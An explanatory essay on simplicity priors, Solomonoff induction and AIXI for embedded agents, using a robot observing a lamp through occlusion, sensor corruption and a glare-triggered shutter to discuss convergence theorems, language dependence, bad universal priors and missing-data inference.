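# Simplicity bias in induction for agents that are part of the world they model and cannot fully observe it

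## What are a simplicity prior and an embedded agent?

Induction is reasoning from what a learner has observed to what it has not, as when someone infers a law from a table of measurements. Infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of observations, and Occam's razor advises preferring the simple ones. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, formalized this advice. He treated hypotheses as computer programs, gave shorter programs more starting weight, and used the ordinary rules of probability to update the weights as observations came in. No computer can run this method exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal and can prove that it predicts extremely well under certain conditions.

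One of those conditions, easily overlooked, is that Solomonoff's learner stands outside the process it predicts and only receives a stream of data. People, animals and robots, by contrast, are physical parts of the world they are learning about. A coat can cover their sensors, a blow can damage their memories, and their own behaviour is among the things they have to predict. Theorists call them embedded agents, where an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Both the theory of induction and agent foundations, the study of ideal reasoning and action, are concerned with how useful a preference for simplicity is to an embedded agent.

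### Measuring simplicity in bits

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two thousand-digit numbers, one random and the other all nines. A very short program can print the nines, but the shortest program that prints the random number is not much shorter than one that contains all thousand digits. The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a string x is written K(x) and is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x on a fixed reference machine. Using a different machine changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on x. For a process that involves chance, described by a rule μ that assigns probabilities to strings, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ.

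A simplicity prior is a starting assignment of probabilities that gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions more weight. Solomonoff's version gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n), so each additional bit halves the weight. There is a physical way to picture this. Feed the reference machine coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of n bits is exactly 2^(−n), and the prior probability of a string x is the chance that a machine fed in this way prints something beginning with x:

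M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out programs that are just shorter ones with padding on the end. Every other program gets some weight, however long and contrived.

The learner then discards every program whose output disagrees with the latest observation, and predicts the next bit from the weights of the programs that remain (Soares, 2015, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*). If a program outputs probabilities instead of definite bits, the learner uses Bayes' rule to multiply the program's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. Bayesian prediction from this prior is called Solomonoff induction.

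For example, suppose a camera faces a lamp and once a minute records 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. Program A treats each reading as the toss of a fair coin. Program B predicts that the lamp alternates, starting with lit. B is 10 bits longer, so before any data the odds are 2^10 to 1, or 1024 to 1, in favour of A. If the lamp does alternate, B gives each reading probability 1 and A gives it 1/2, so every reading doubles the odds of B relative to A. This doubling is what "one bit of better prediction" means. After ten readings the two programs are equally probable, and after twenty the odds are 1024 to 1 in favour of B.

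B catches up with A quickly, but a single reading out of turn eliminates it for good. Suppose a more cautious program of the same length gives the alternating reading probability 0.9. It gains about 0.85 bits on A when it is right and loses about 2.3 when it is wrong. If the lamp alternates nine times in ten, the program gains about half a bit per reading on average. Like B, it needs ten bits of better prediction to offset its ten extra bits of description, which takes about nineteen readings.

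### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Suppose that some computable process μ generates the data, meaning that a program could calculate its probabilities. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on how wrong his predictor can be about such a process. In the form that Rathmanner and Hutter give, it concerns the gap at each step between the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol and the true ones. Square those gaps, take the expected value, and add up over all time:

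Σ (expected squared error at step t) < K(μ) · ln 2 + a constant.

The total is finite although the number of steps is infinite, so the errors must shrink towards zero, and the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. For example, if a process has a description of 100 bits, the bound is about 69, ignoring the additive constant. A predictor that is off by 0.1 on each of two possible outcomes adds 0.02 to the total at that step, so it can be that wrong on at most about 3,500 steps in expectation, however long the sequence is. This holds even if the process is not stationary or repetitive.

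This bound holds because the predictor's probability for any string x is a sum of nonnegative contributions from all the hypotheses, and the true process μ contributes 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). The predictor therefore assigns what actually happens at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ assigns it. The ratio between the two probabilities shrinks each time the predictor does worse than μ, but it can't fall below 2^(−K(μ)), so the predictor's total loss can exceed μ's by at most K(μ) bits. The expected squared error at each step is at most the expected excess loss at that step, measured in natural logarithms, so the expected total squared error is at most K(μ) ln 2. Description length matters here only because it sets the weight of μ. A learner with any other prior that gave μ a positive weight w would also converge, with ln(1/w) in place of K(μ) ln 2.

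The argument assumes realizability, which means that the true process is among the hypotheses the learner considers and so has some share of the prior. Game theorists call this a prior with a "grain of truth". The assumption seems mild for Solomonoff's learner, because its hypotheses include every computable process. If it fails, a weaker guarantee still holds, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives for any learner that mixes a pool of predictors. On every sequence, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the pool by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's starting weight, where the loss on each reading is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to it. The learner therefore predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, even if all its hypotheses are false.

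That guarantee covers only predictions. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list what can go wrong without realizability: the learner's probabilities may swing back and forth forever or be badly calibrated, and it may misjudge causal structure and quantities it does not directly observe. The last problem matters a good deal for a learner with limited sensors, because it could predict its data about as well as its best hypothesis does and still have a poor picture of what produces them.

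A program may print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, and no general procedure can identify such programs in advance and exclude them. Solomonoff's prior therefore contains hypotheses whose probabilities sum to less than one. After some history, a hypothesis might give 1/2 to a 1 and 1/4 to a 0, with the remaining quarter going to no further output. A probability assignment whose total may fall short of one is called a semimeasure. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two readings of the missing quarter. It could be a real chance that the sequence ends, or it could be a defect of the predictor, which leaves unspecified how the quarter divides between 1 and 0. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device that lets the class of hypotheses contain its own weighted mixture.

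### AIXI, Alexei and Emmy

Solomonoff's learner only predicts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that also acts, called AIXI. At each step AIXI sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in actions and put out observations and rewards, with shorter programs again getting more weight. To choose an action, it keeps the programs that fit its history and calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, assuming it will keep choosing well as new observations come in. It takes the first action of the best course, then repeats the process with the new observation and reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI need not do best in any particular environment, but no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments,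 weighted by the simplicity prior. Demski and Garrabrant note that this is nearly the definition of AIXI, and that the known optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

AIXI does not need to see everything. Its observations may carry only partial information about the state of the environment, as Genewein and colleagues note. What it does need is a wall. Soares describes Solomonoff's set-up as a complete separation of agent and environment with one slit in it, through which observations come in, and Hutter's as the same with a second slit for actions to go out. An agent of this sort, separate from its environment and joined to it only by fixed input and output channels, is a Cartesian agent, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. ("Dualistic" and "decoupled" are other words for it.)

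Demski and Garrabrant explain the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only with the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she tries to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an exact model of it. Her body and brain are made of the same stuff as everything around her, and she has no clean boundary where inputs arrive and outputs leave. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment she models and acts in. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but nobody has a comparably good theory of Emmy.

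A game that Soares devised shows why drawing the wall between agent and environment more carefully does not rescue the Cartesian picture. An agent can take one prize from a box, or it can crack the box open and take ten, but cracking the box requires an enormous computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys every prize if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent's thinking therefore changes the outcome directly, without going through an output channel, and a theory in which only chosen actions affect the world cannot represent this effect.

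There are several ways to include the agent in the mathematics. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer and the agent as a computation that the environment simulates. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace hypotheses about the environment with hypotheses about a "universe" that includes the agent's own behavior, so that the agent predicts its actions along with its observations. Both are attempts at part of what Soares calls naturalized induction, the problem of how an embedded agent should learn about the world that contains and computes it. Soares thought in 2015 that even a statement of the problem was missing, because it was unclear which possible worlds should count as containing a given agent, how to score the agent's success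 when the world can alter the agent, and what "simple" should mean for a whole reality.

### The robot and the lamp

The worked example of the camera and lamp has so far been Cartesian, with a string of 1s and 0s arriving from an unspecified source. In the embedded version, the camera belongs to a robot, and the camera, the memory that stores its readings and the processor that does the updating are all objects in the same room as the lamp. Light from the lamp reaches the sensor, and a current runs to the memory. The processor warms the air as it works. The robot's arm can reach both the lamp's switch and the camera's lens.

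This robot can fail to observe its world fully for different reasons. For example, a timer behind a cupboard door controls the lamp, and the camera never points that way. The timer is hidden state, a part of the world's condition that the robot's observations do not reveal. All the readings are accurate, and Solomonoff induction has no special difficulty here, because a program can simulate a timer that never appears in its output.

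Then a coat slips off its hook and covers the lens. This is occlusion, the blocking of a sensor so that its data contain no information about part of the world. The camera still works and keeps producing readings, but they are all 0 whether the lamp is on or off.

The sensor may also develop a fault and record 1 while the lamp is dark. This is corruption, a change to a reading or a memory that makes it differ from what the robot takes it to report. Heat from the processor can also corrupt the robot's memory by flipping a stored bit, and the robot then updates on a history that never happened. This cannot happen to a Cartesian learner, which by assumption has an exact record of its past.

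The robot may be unable to distinguish these conditions using only its own data. It would record ten 0s in a row if the lamp were off, if a coat covered the lens, or if the sensor had died. Each explanation corresponds to programs that print ten 0s, so the data eliminate none of them. Each explanation also describes a room, while the data are a string, so it needs a bridge hypothesis to specify which physical events the string records.

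Solomonoff's theorem limits how badly a learner can predict the next reading in the string, provided that readings continue, the record of past readings is exact, and the process behind them is among the learner's hypotheses. The robot cannot assume any of these conditions. Its readings may stop, its memory may change, and the process behind its readings includes the robot itself, running the predictor whose accuracy is in question. The theorem also does not cover inferences about the lamp, which matter to the robot. How much of the guarantee still holds for such a learner, and does a preference for short programs help or mislead it where the guarantee does not hold?

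## Why expect simple hypotheses to predict well?

The claim that simplicity is a good guide can mean that the world is probably simple, that a learner with a simplicity prior eventually predicts well in any computable world, or that a learner who sticks to simple models is less likely to mistake accidents in the data for patterns. People often treat these claims as interchangeable, although each has its own assumptions. Theorems support the last two, but neither proof requires short hypotheses to be likelier than long ones.

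### Is the world simple?

The best evidence that the world is simple is that methods biased towards simplicity work. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) observes that much of the data people want to learn from is structured enough to compress. It gives the example of deep neural networks, which are strongly biased towards functions with short descriptions. These networks can learn simple Boolean functions (rules that map a string of 0s and 1s to yes or no), but averaged over all Boolean functions, most of which are complex, they do no better than chance. Their success in practice therefore suggests that the data they are used on are unusually simple. Keinath-Esmail and Louis see explaining this simplicity as the key open question.

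The past success of simple hypotheses can't show that they will keep working, because that inference is itself an induction. Counting possibilities doesn't help either. After ten readings of 0 from the robot's camera, the next ten readings can go 1,024 ways. If the learner gives all of these the same weight, the eleventh reading is 1 in exactly half of them, and the learner has learned nothing from the first ten. To expect another 0, it must already give more weight to orderly continuations.

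Mathematics alone gives only a weak reason to favour short hypotheses. At most a hundred hypotheses can each have a probability of 1% or more, at most a thousand can have 0.1% or more, and so on, so any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must give very small weights to all sufficiently long ones. But a prior could prefer million-bit hypotheses to all shorter ones and taper off only after that, so this argument gives no reason to prefer a 10-bit hypothesis to a 20-bit one.

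### Convergence without a simple world

The convergence theorem assumes that the world is computable, but not that it is simple, which probably makes it the strongest argument for Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg points out that it is hard to evaluate whether nature is computable.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity has much to do with the result, since the proof only needs the true process to have positive weight. A theorem about how to represent Solomonoff's priors supports this doubt. Suppose we generate the random program by flipping a biased coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, instead of a fair coin. A program of ten 1s has weight 0.35 and a program of three 0s has weight 0.001, so the longer program is far more probable. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields exactly the same collection of priors as the fair coin. Mixing the hypotheses directly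 with any computable set of positive weights also yields that collection. Sterkenburg concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation.

A learner that favours short programs makes fewer errors when the true program is short, but a learner with different weights does well in a different set of worlds. Faster learning therefore supports the razor only if the actual world has a short program, which is again a claim about the world.

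### Simple models and overfitting

Overfitting means fitting accidental features of a sample. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, bases an argument for simplicity on the standard theory of overfitting. In that theory, a learner receives labelled examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. It then picks, from a fixed class of rules, the one with the fewest errors on those examples. The question is whether that rule will do about as well on new cases.

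The answer depends on how flexible the class is. Statisticians measure this by its VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the robot wants to predict from the hour whether the lamp is on, and considers only rules of the form "on from hour h until midnight". For any single hour, some rule gives "on" and another gives "off". But no rule gives "on" at one hour and "off" at a later one, so the rules can't label any two hours in every possible way, and the VC dimension is 1. If the robot instead considers every possible set of hours, it can label all 24 hours in every possible way, so the VC dimension is 24.

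For a class of dimension d, the number of examples that guarantees an error within ε of the best rule in the class, with probability 1 − δ, is proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

give or take constant factors. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is about 3, so moving from dimension 1 to dimension 24 raises this quantity from 4/ε² to 27/ε², almost sevenfold. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for a guarantee.

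Sterkenburg concludes, by means-ends reasoning, that a learner who wants a guarantee should express what it already knows as a class of rules with the lowest dimension it can manage. He doesn't have to assume that the truth is simple. But the guarantee is only relative to the class. If the lamp is on in the morning and again in the evening, the robot can reliably find the best "on from hour h" rule and still predict badly. A class with only one rule has dimension 0 and the best possible guarantee, but it leaves the learner nothing to learn, so prior knowledge has to limit how far the learner simplifies.

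A learner that doesn't know enough to choose one class of hypotheses can rank several classes by dimension and penalize rules from the more flexible ones. Sterkenburg's 2026 sequel, also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, extends the means-ends argument to this method, which accepts a somewhat worse fit to the data for a simpler rule.

The simplicity here is a property of classes of rules, not of individual rules. A class of two rules is very simple even if each rule is a million bits long. The class of sine curves sin(αx) has infinite VC dimension, even though the curves differ only in the number α. Solomonoff's pool of hypotheses contains a program for every labelling of every finite set of cases, so its VC dimension is also infinite and the basic theorem gives it no guarantee. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) find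 a similar gap in recent explanations of deep learning, which rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. They argue that no theorem connects that property to good prediction, and that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

### Would complex hypotheses do as well?

A well-known result does seem to favour short individual hypotheses. In 1987 Blumer and colleagues proved that an "Occam algorithm" learns well. They defined this as an efficient method that always returns a rule that fits its examples and is fairly short relative to their number. The proof relies on counting the short rules. There are about two million descriptions of at most 20 bits. A rule that is wrong on a tenth of all cases has a probability of 0.9^200, or about 7 in ten billion, of fitting 200 independent examples by luck. The probability that any of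 the two million does so is at most about 0.15%, so if one of these rules fits all 200 examples, it is very likely a good one.

Daniel Herrmann objected in 2020 that length matters here only because it limits the number of rules considered. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis summarize him, an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considered only the two million most complex rules would need exactly as many examples as one that considered the same number of short rules. Herrmann added that if the true rule is not among the short ones, using an Occam algorithm requires tacitly assuming that some short rule resembles it closely enough to fit the sample. He also objected that which rules are short depends on the language used to express them.

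Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that a class usually has no most complex rules, because it may have infinitely many descriptions with no upper limit on their length. They also reject the charge about resemblance, because the length limit in an Occam algorithm is never lower than the length of the true rule, so the search always includes that rule. A learner can reach a high enough limit by raising it step by step, without knowing what the true rule looks like. An arbitrary selection of two million rules might not include the true rule. They imagine a true rule whose code number comes from a Ramanujan prime and a digit of the Riemann zeta function. A learner who knew this could search only such numbers and learn quickly, but other learners would have no reason to search there.

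The reply seems right about the algorithms, but it doesn't justify Occam's razor. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simple hypotheses more credible. Description length is a convenient way to order an infinite class of rules, because it starts at zero and each step up adds only finitely many rules. They think any other discrete index with a lowest value could work in principle.

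### Two languages that disagree

So far we have taken the measure of length for granted. Suppose the camera has recorded ten 0s and the robot compares two hypotheses. "Steady" predicts 0 forever, while "Switch" predicts ten 0s and then 1s forever. In an ordinary programming language, Steady is shorter because Switch needs a counter. Say Steady takes 3 bits and Switch takes 11.

A second language has different basic symbols. The symbol *zo* prints 0 for the first ten readings and 1 afterwards, and *oz* prints 1 for the first ten readings and 0 afterwards. In this language, Switch is "print *zo* forever", which takes 3 bits. Steady now needs the counter. It is "print *zo* ten times, then *oz* forever", which takes 11 bits. Both hypotheses fit all ten readings, but a robot using the first language favours Steady by 256 to 1, and one using the second favours Switch by the same odds.

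In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) uses a similar pair of programs and connects it to Nelson Goodman's riddle about "grue" emeralds, which are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Calling the second language contrived doesn't help without an account of what makes a language natural, and the theory has none.

The usual defence is that the choice of language matters less with more data. Programs in one language can be translated into another by adding a fixed number of bits, and Neth shows that any two Solomonoff priors, once normalized so that their probabilities sum to one, almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. Sterkenburg points out that this depends on the order of the choices. The difference in complexity per observation shrinks towards zero if two languages are fixed before the data grow. But any actual learner starts with fixed data, and there are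 always languages that give those data complexities as far apart as one likes.

Neth objects that this defence conflicts with another one. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, and its defenders answer that a learner can approximate it. But computable approximations need not come to agree. The reason comes from an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can produce a sequence on which the predictor never does better than guessing. At each step, the program runs the predictor and writes down a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. If the predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, for example, the program can write 0 every time, and the predictor will still give a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is 1.

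Every computable approximation therefore has a blind spot, and different approximations can have different ones. Two approximations may each assign positive probability to shared evidence pushing them towards maximal disagreement. Admitting only approximations with the same blind spots would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid. So a defender of Solomonoff induction can keep long-run agreement or a usable method, but has no guarantee of both. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine and limits on computation, so advice to approximate the ideal doesn't exclude any computable method.

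### A machine that stops AIXI from exploring

For a pure predictor, an unlucky choice of machine adds a finite number of bits to its total loss. For an agent that acts, the harm can be permanent, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their proof works for any computable policy, such as "keep the robot's arm still". It uses an environment that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments while the arm is still, but gives zero reward forever once the arm moves, an outcome they call hell. This environment is a computable addition to the mixture, so some universal machine has a very short program for it.

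The construction gives the hell environment weight 1/2 and scales the ordinary mixture down to weight ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the hell environment has about 99% of the total weight. While the arm stays still, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can change that 99%. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and moving the arm can earn reward only if AIXI is not in the hell environment, which it gives a probability of about 1%. The expected reward for moving the arm is therefore below 0.01, and AIXI keeps still as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If a coat covers the camera, AIXI never lifts it, and so never learns that lifting it would have been safe.

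The bad machine doesn't have to be very unusual, since with ε = 0.01, programs for the original machine need only about seven extra bits to run on it. A predictor would make up that loss after a little data, but AIXI avoids the data that would correct it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture.

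Leike and Hutter also construct a machine that makes AIXI indifferent. Each program for this machine begins with a block of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and every scrambling is equally likely. An agent whose lifetime is no longer than this block expects the same reward whatever it does.

These results have limits. AIXI abandons the dogmatic policy once its expected future reward falls below ε, and an agent that looks only one step ahead still predicts sequences well. In worlds where the agent can see the full state and recover from any mistake, a sufficiently far-sighted Bayesian agent eventually acts well. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that explores more and whose average performance approaches the optimum on any machine, but this variant must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

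Leike and Hutter describe their bad machines as unnatural and hope their results will guide a search for natural ones. They report one serious attempt, by Markus Müller in 2010, which ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists. Requiring short translation programs between machines does not solve the problem either, because someone must still choose which machine to measure the others against.

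### Premises that embedding threatens

The choice of machine is a problem for every learner, embedded or not. The theorems also depend on assumptions that seem reasonable for a learner outside its world but less reasonable for the robot.

These arguments assume that the hypothesis class contains the truth or, in the overfitting argument, at least a good rule. Putnam's sequence shows how a world could fall outside a computable learner's hypothesis class. The world would have to run the learner's predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, which is possible if the world contains the predictor.

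These arguments assume that data keep arriving whatever the learner predicts and whether or not it survives. Sterkenburg remarks that the learning problem changes if the data can stop. Statistical learning theory also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Sterkenburg quotes the philosopher Kevin Kelly's objection that beliefs guide actions, which can change that distribution, and accepts it as a limit on the theory's scope.

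Anyone who relies on these theorems for knowledge of the world assumes that every relevant fact eventually shows up in the data. But AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows, and generally not the value of actions it never takes. If two different rooms would produce the same readings forever, the theorems do not distinguish between them, so any preference for one comes from the prior.

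## What should the agent believe about what its sensor cannot see?

Suppose the robot's camera has recorded the lamp for 1,000 frames, with the lamp lit on every odd frame and dark on every even one. A coat then covers the lens for 101 frames until someone removes it. Assume for simplicity that a covered camera records a blank, which the robot can always tell apart from a dark lamp. (All numbers about the robot in this section are illustrative.) What should the robot believe about the lamp during those 101 frames?

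### Three accounts of a covered lamp

One hypothesis, Continue, is that the lamp keeps alternating behind the coat. Under Freeze, the lamp stops alternating when something covers the camera and resumes from the same point when the camera is uncovered. Under Vanish, the lamp ceases to exist behind the coat, and another appears when the coat comes off, at the point in the cycle the old lamp would have reached.

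Continue has the shortest program, because Freeze and Vanish both need an extra rule connecting the lamp to the coat. If Freeze is 8 bits longer than Continue and Vanish is 12 bits longer, then while the coat is on, the robot favours Continue over Freeze by 256 to 1 and over Vanish by 4,096 to 1.

The first uncovered frame is number 1,102, which is even, so under Continue the lamp is dark. Under Freeze the lamp went dark on frame 1,000 and then stopped, so the next frame the camera sees is lit. Either result rules out one of the hypotheses immediately, and the 256 to 1 odds don't matter. If both programs allow a 1% chance that any frame differs from the expected one, deciding between them takes slightly longer. A lit lamp on frame 1,102 multiplies the odds for Freeze by 99, which leaves Continue ahead by about 2.6 to 1. A second frame that fits Freeze puts Freeze ahead by about 38 to 1.

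If the coat had stayed on for 100 frames, the first uncovered frame would have been number 1,101. The lamp would be lit on that frame under both hypotheses, and they would agree on every later frame too, until another coat fell. But coats that fall often and stay on for varying times will cover an odd number of frames about half the time, and each of those gaps separates Continue from Freeze. Temporary occlusion is therefore a fairly mild problem for Solomonoff induction. What the lamp does behind the coat affects what the camera sees afterwards, and the convergence theorem applies to those later frames as it does to any others. (A camera that never sees again is another matter.)

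Vanish is harder to deal with because it gives every possible frame the same probability as Continue does, which makes the two observationally equivalent. Each new reading multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the odds stay at 4,096 to 1 forever. The robot is 99.98% confident that the lamp did not vanish, only because Vanish's program is 12 bits longer. We saw earlier that an odd choice of programming language can make a learner favour the wrong prediction until data correct it, but no data could correct a wrong belief about whether the lamp vanished. On a machine with a basic instruction for objects that vanish behind coats, Continue would need the extra rule, and the robot would be permanently confident that the lamp had gone.

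### Unseen things that simple laws imply

Most people would still say that the robot should believe in the lamp. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, defends beliefs of this kind with a more extreme case in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A photon leaves Earth for empty space. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, then after some point nothing that happens to the photon can ever affect anyone here. Yudkowsky asks whether the photon then stops existing.

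Yudkowsky thinks the agent should not believe that photons vanish once they are out of reach. He uses Solomonoff's measure of simplicity, the length of a program, which depends on the laws in the program and not on how many things obey them. If a program contains 100 bits of equations, applying them to another billion galaxies takes more memory but no more code. A universe that deletes such photons needs an additional law, so its program is longer.

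Yudkowsky thinks that the robot, like anyone else, should judge whether the photon still exists by the laws of physics, rather than by directly weighing a world with the photon against a world without it. A great deal of evidence supports those laws, and they imply that the photon survives, so its survival is at least as probable as they are. He calls this belief in the implied invisible. He contrasts it with belief in the additional invisible, such as a speck of dust that the photon happened to hit on its way. No evidence bears on the speck, so its probability should stay where it started, and he doubts that such beliefs are ever worth having. By this standard, the lit lamp on frame 1,001 is an implied invisible, because it follows from a rule that 1,000 frames support, and the disappearance in Vanish is an additional one.

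In reply to a commenter on his essay, Yudkowsky argues that belief in the photon can matter to a decision. The commenter had objected that there is nothing to argue about, because people who deny the photon expect exactly the same experiences as people who affirm it. Yudkowsky's example is a spaceship that could found a colony so distant that no message from it would ever reach Earth. Whether the launch is worth the effort depends on whether the colonists will go on existing. In a later essay, *The Fabric of Real Things*, he considers the claim that particles in the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake in 2003. Nobody can test the claim, but he regards it as meaningful and false.

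Another commenter objected that a simulation needs its particles' starting positions as well as laws, so more particles mean a longer program. Yudkowsky partly accepts this in his essay, where he says that extra particles do count if the theory's predictions depend on exactly where they start. The objection matters little for the lamp, because the program must specify whether the lamp is lit on odd or even frames, and it already needed that bit for the visible frames.

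The robot still relies on its prior when it distinguishes implied things from additional ones. The 1,000 visible frames support "the lamp always alternates" and "the lamp alternates when nothing covers the camera" equally well, and only the first implies anything about the covered frames. Choosing the first means using Occam's razor again, and also assuming that whatever hides the lamp is unrelated to what the lamp is doing.

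### A shutter that reacts to the lamp

Suppose now that the lamp is lit at random in half of all frames. Instead of a coat, the camera has an automatic shutter that protects it from glare. The shutter closes with probability 0.9 when the lamp is lit and 0.1 when it is dark, and the robot doesn't know this. In the long run:

- the camera sees a lit lamp in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of frames;
- it sees a dark lamp in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of frames;
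- it records a blank in the remaining 50%.

We will call the true account Linked. In a rival account, Unlinked, the shutter closes half the time whether or not the lamp is lit, and the lamp is lit in only 10% of frames. The camera would then see a lit lamp in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of frames and a dark one in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, and the other 50% would be blank. Linked gives the same figures, so a robot that believes Unlinked predicts its readings exactly as well as one that believes Linked.

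But the robot is badly wrong about the room. It believes the lamp is lit 10% of the time, but it is actually lit 50% of the time. The error is larger when the shutter is closed, because the lamp is lit in 90% of the blank frames and the robot believes 10%. If a bulb lasts 1,000 lit hours, the robot plans to replace it after 10,000 hours, but the bulb fails after about 2,000.

Unlinked is simpler than Linked only because it leaves out the connection between lamp and shutter. Both accounts need one fair coin and one coin that lands the same way nine times in ten. In Unlinked, the fair coin controls the shutter and the biased coin controls the lamp. In Linked, the fair coin controls the lamp, and the biased coin determines whether the shutter matches it, closed for lit and open for dark. If that connection takes 5 bits to describe, the robot favours Unlinked by 32 to 1, so it is 97% confident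 in a false account of the room and never changes its mind.

Other accounts fit as well as these two. The robot can suppose that the lamp is lit in any fraction of the blank frames and then find shutter settings that reproduce the data. Every row below gives 5% lit, 45% dark and 50% blank.

| Lamp lit, blank frames only | Lamp lit, all frames | Shutter closes when lamp is lit | Shutter closes when lamp is dark |
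|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| 10% (Unlinked) | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 83% | 36% |
| 90% (Linked) | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 55% | 91% | 0% |

### When a blank is evidence

Statisticians have studied this problem for half a century, because surveys and medical trials often have missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when a Bayesian can ignore the process that causes the gaps. The data must be missing at random, which means roughly that, given the values we can see, the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the values it hides. The parameters of that process must also be "distinct" from the ones we want to learn about, so that if the robot discovers how often the shutter closes, it can't learn from that alone how often the lamp is lit. Rubin found these to be the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always gives correct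 inferences.

A coat that slips off its hook for reasons unrelated to the lamp satisfies the randomness condition, so the robot could treat the 101 blanks as a mere gap and carry the alternation through it. The glare shutter violates that condition. A simplicity prior can also violate the distinctness condition, even when the coat's falls are unrelated to the lamp. A program that uses one number for both the lamp's rate and the coat's rate is shorter than one that stores two, so learning one rate shifts the robot's beliefs about the other.

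The robot can correct for a milder kind of dependence between blanks and the lamp. Suppose the lamp is mostly lit in the evening, and evening draughts also knock the coat off its hook. Blanks and lit lamps then tend to occur together, but within any given hour they may be unrelated. A robot that records the time can estimate how often the lamp is lit in each hour and combine the results. Stef van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* reserves the stricter term "missing completely at random" for cases where every data point has the same chance of being missing, so the term would not apply here, because the coat falls more often in the evening. Rubin argued in 1977 that the more background variables an investigator records, the more confident the investigator can be that they account for the gaps. The econometrician Charles Manski replies that this has no general foundation,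 since data can be missing at random given a few variables and stop being so when we add another. With the glare shutter, recording the time would not help, because the shutter responds to the light itself.

Rubin's condition is a special case of a more general one. Observations often narrow the possibilities rather than leaving a complete blank, and crossing out the excluded possibilities and rescaling the rest can give the wrong answer. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) has an example with a die. If the roll is 1 or 2, you learn only that it was in the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. If it is 5 or 6, you learn that it was in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If it is 3 or 4, a fair coin determines which of these sets you hear about. Suppose you hear {1, 2, 3, 4}. The chance of a 3 or a 4 is then 1/3, because a 1 or a 2 always produces this message and a 3 or a 4 produces it only half the time. Crossing out 5 and 6 and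 treating the four remaining numbers as equally likely would give 1/2.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern explain when the shortcut is safe. The observation must be equally likely in every state of the world that fits it, a condition called coarsening at random. The die fails this condition because the chance of hearing {1, 2, 3, 4} is 1 for some rolls and 1/2 for others. The glare shutter fails it too, because the chance of a blank is 0.9 when the lamp is lit and 0.1 when it is dark. Suppose the robot somehow knew that the lamp was lit half the time. If it treated a blank as no information, it would keep its probability that the lamp is lit at 50%, whereas knowing how the shutter worked would let it raise that probability to 0.45/0.50, or 90%.

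Grünwald and Halpern prove that coarsening at random, the condition that makes the shortcut safe, is guaranteed only when the possible observations never overlap. A blank is compatible with both a lit and a dark lamp, so it overlaps with both of the camera's other readings, and the condition is not guaranteed. It can still hold for a camera, but the robot needs a reason to think it does.

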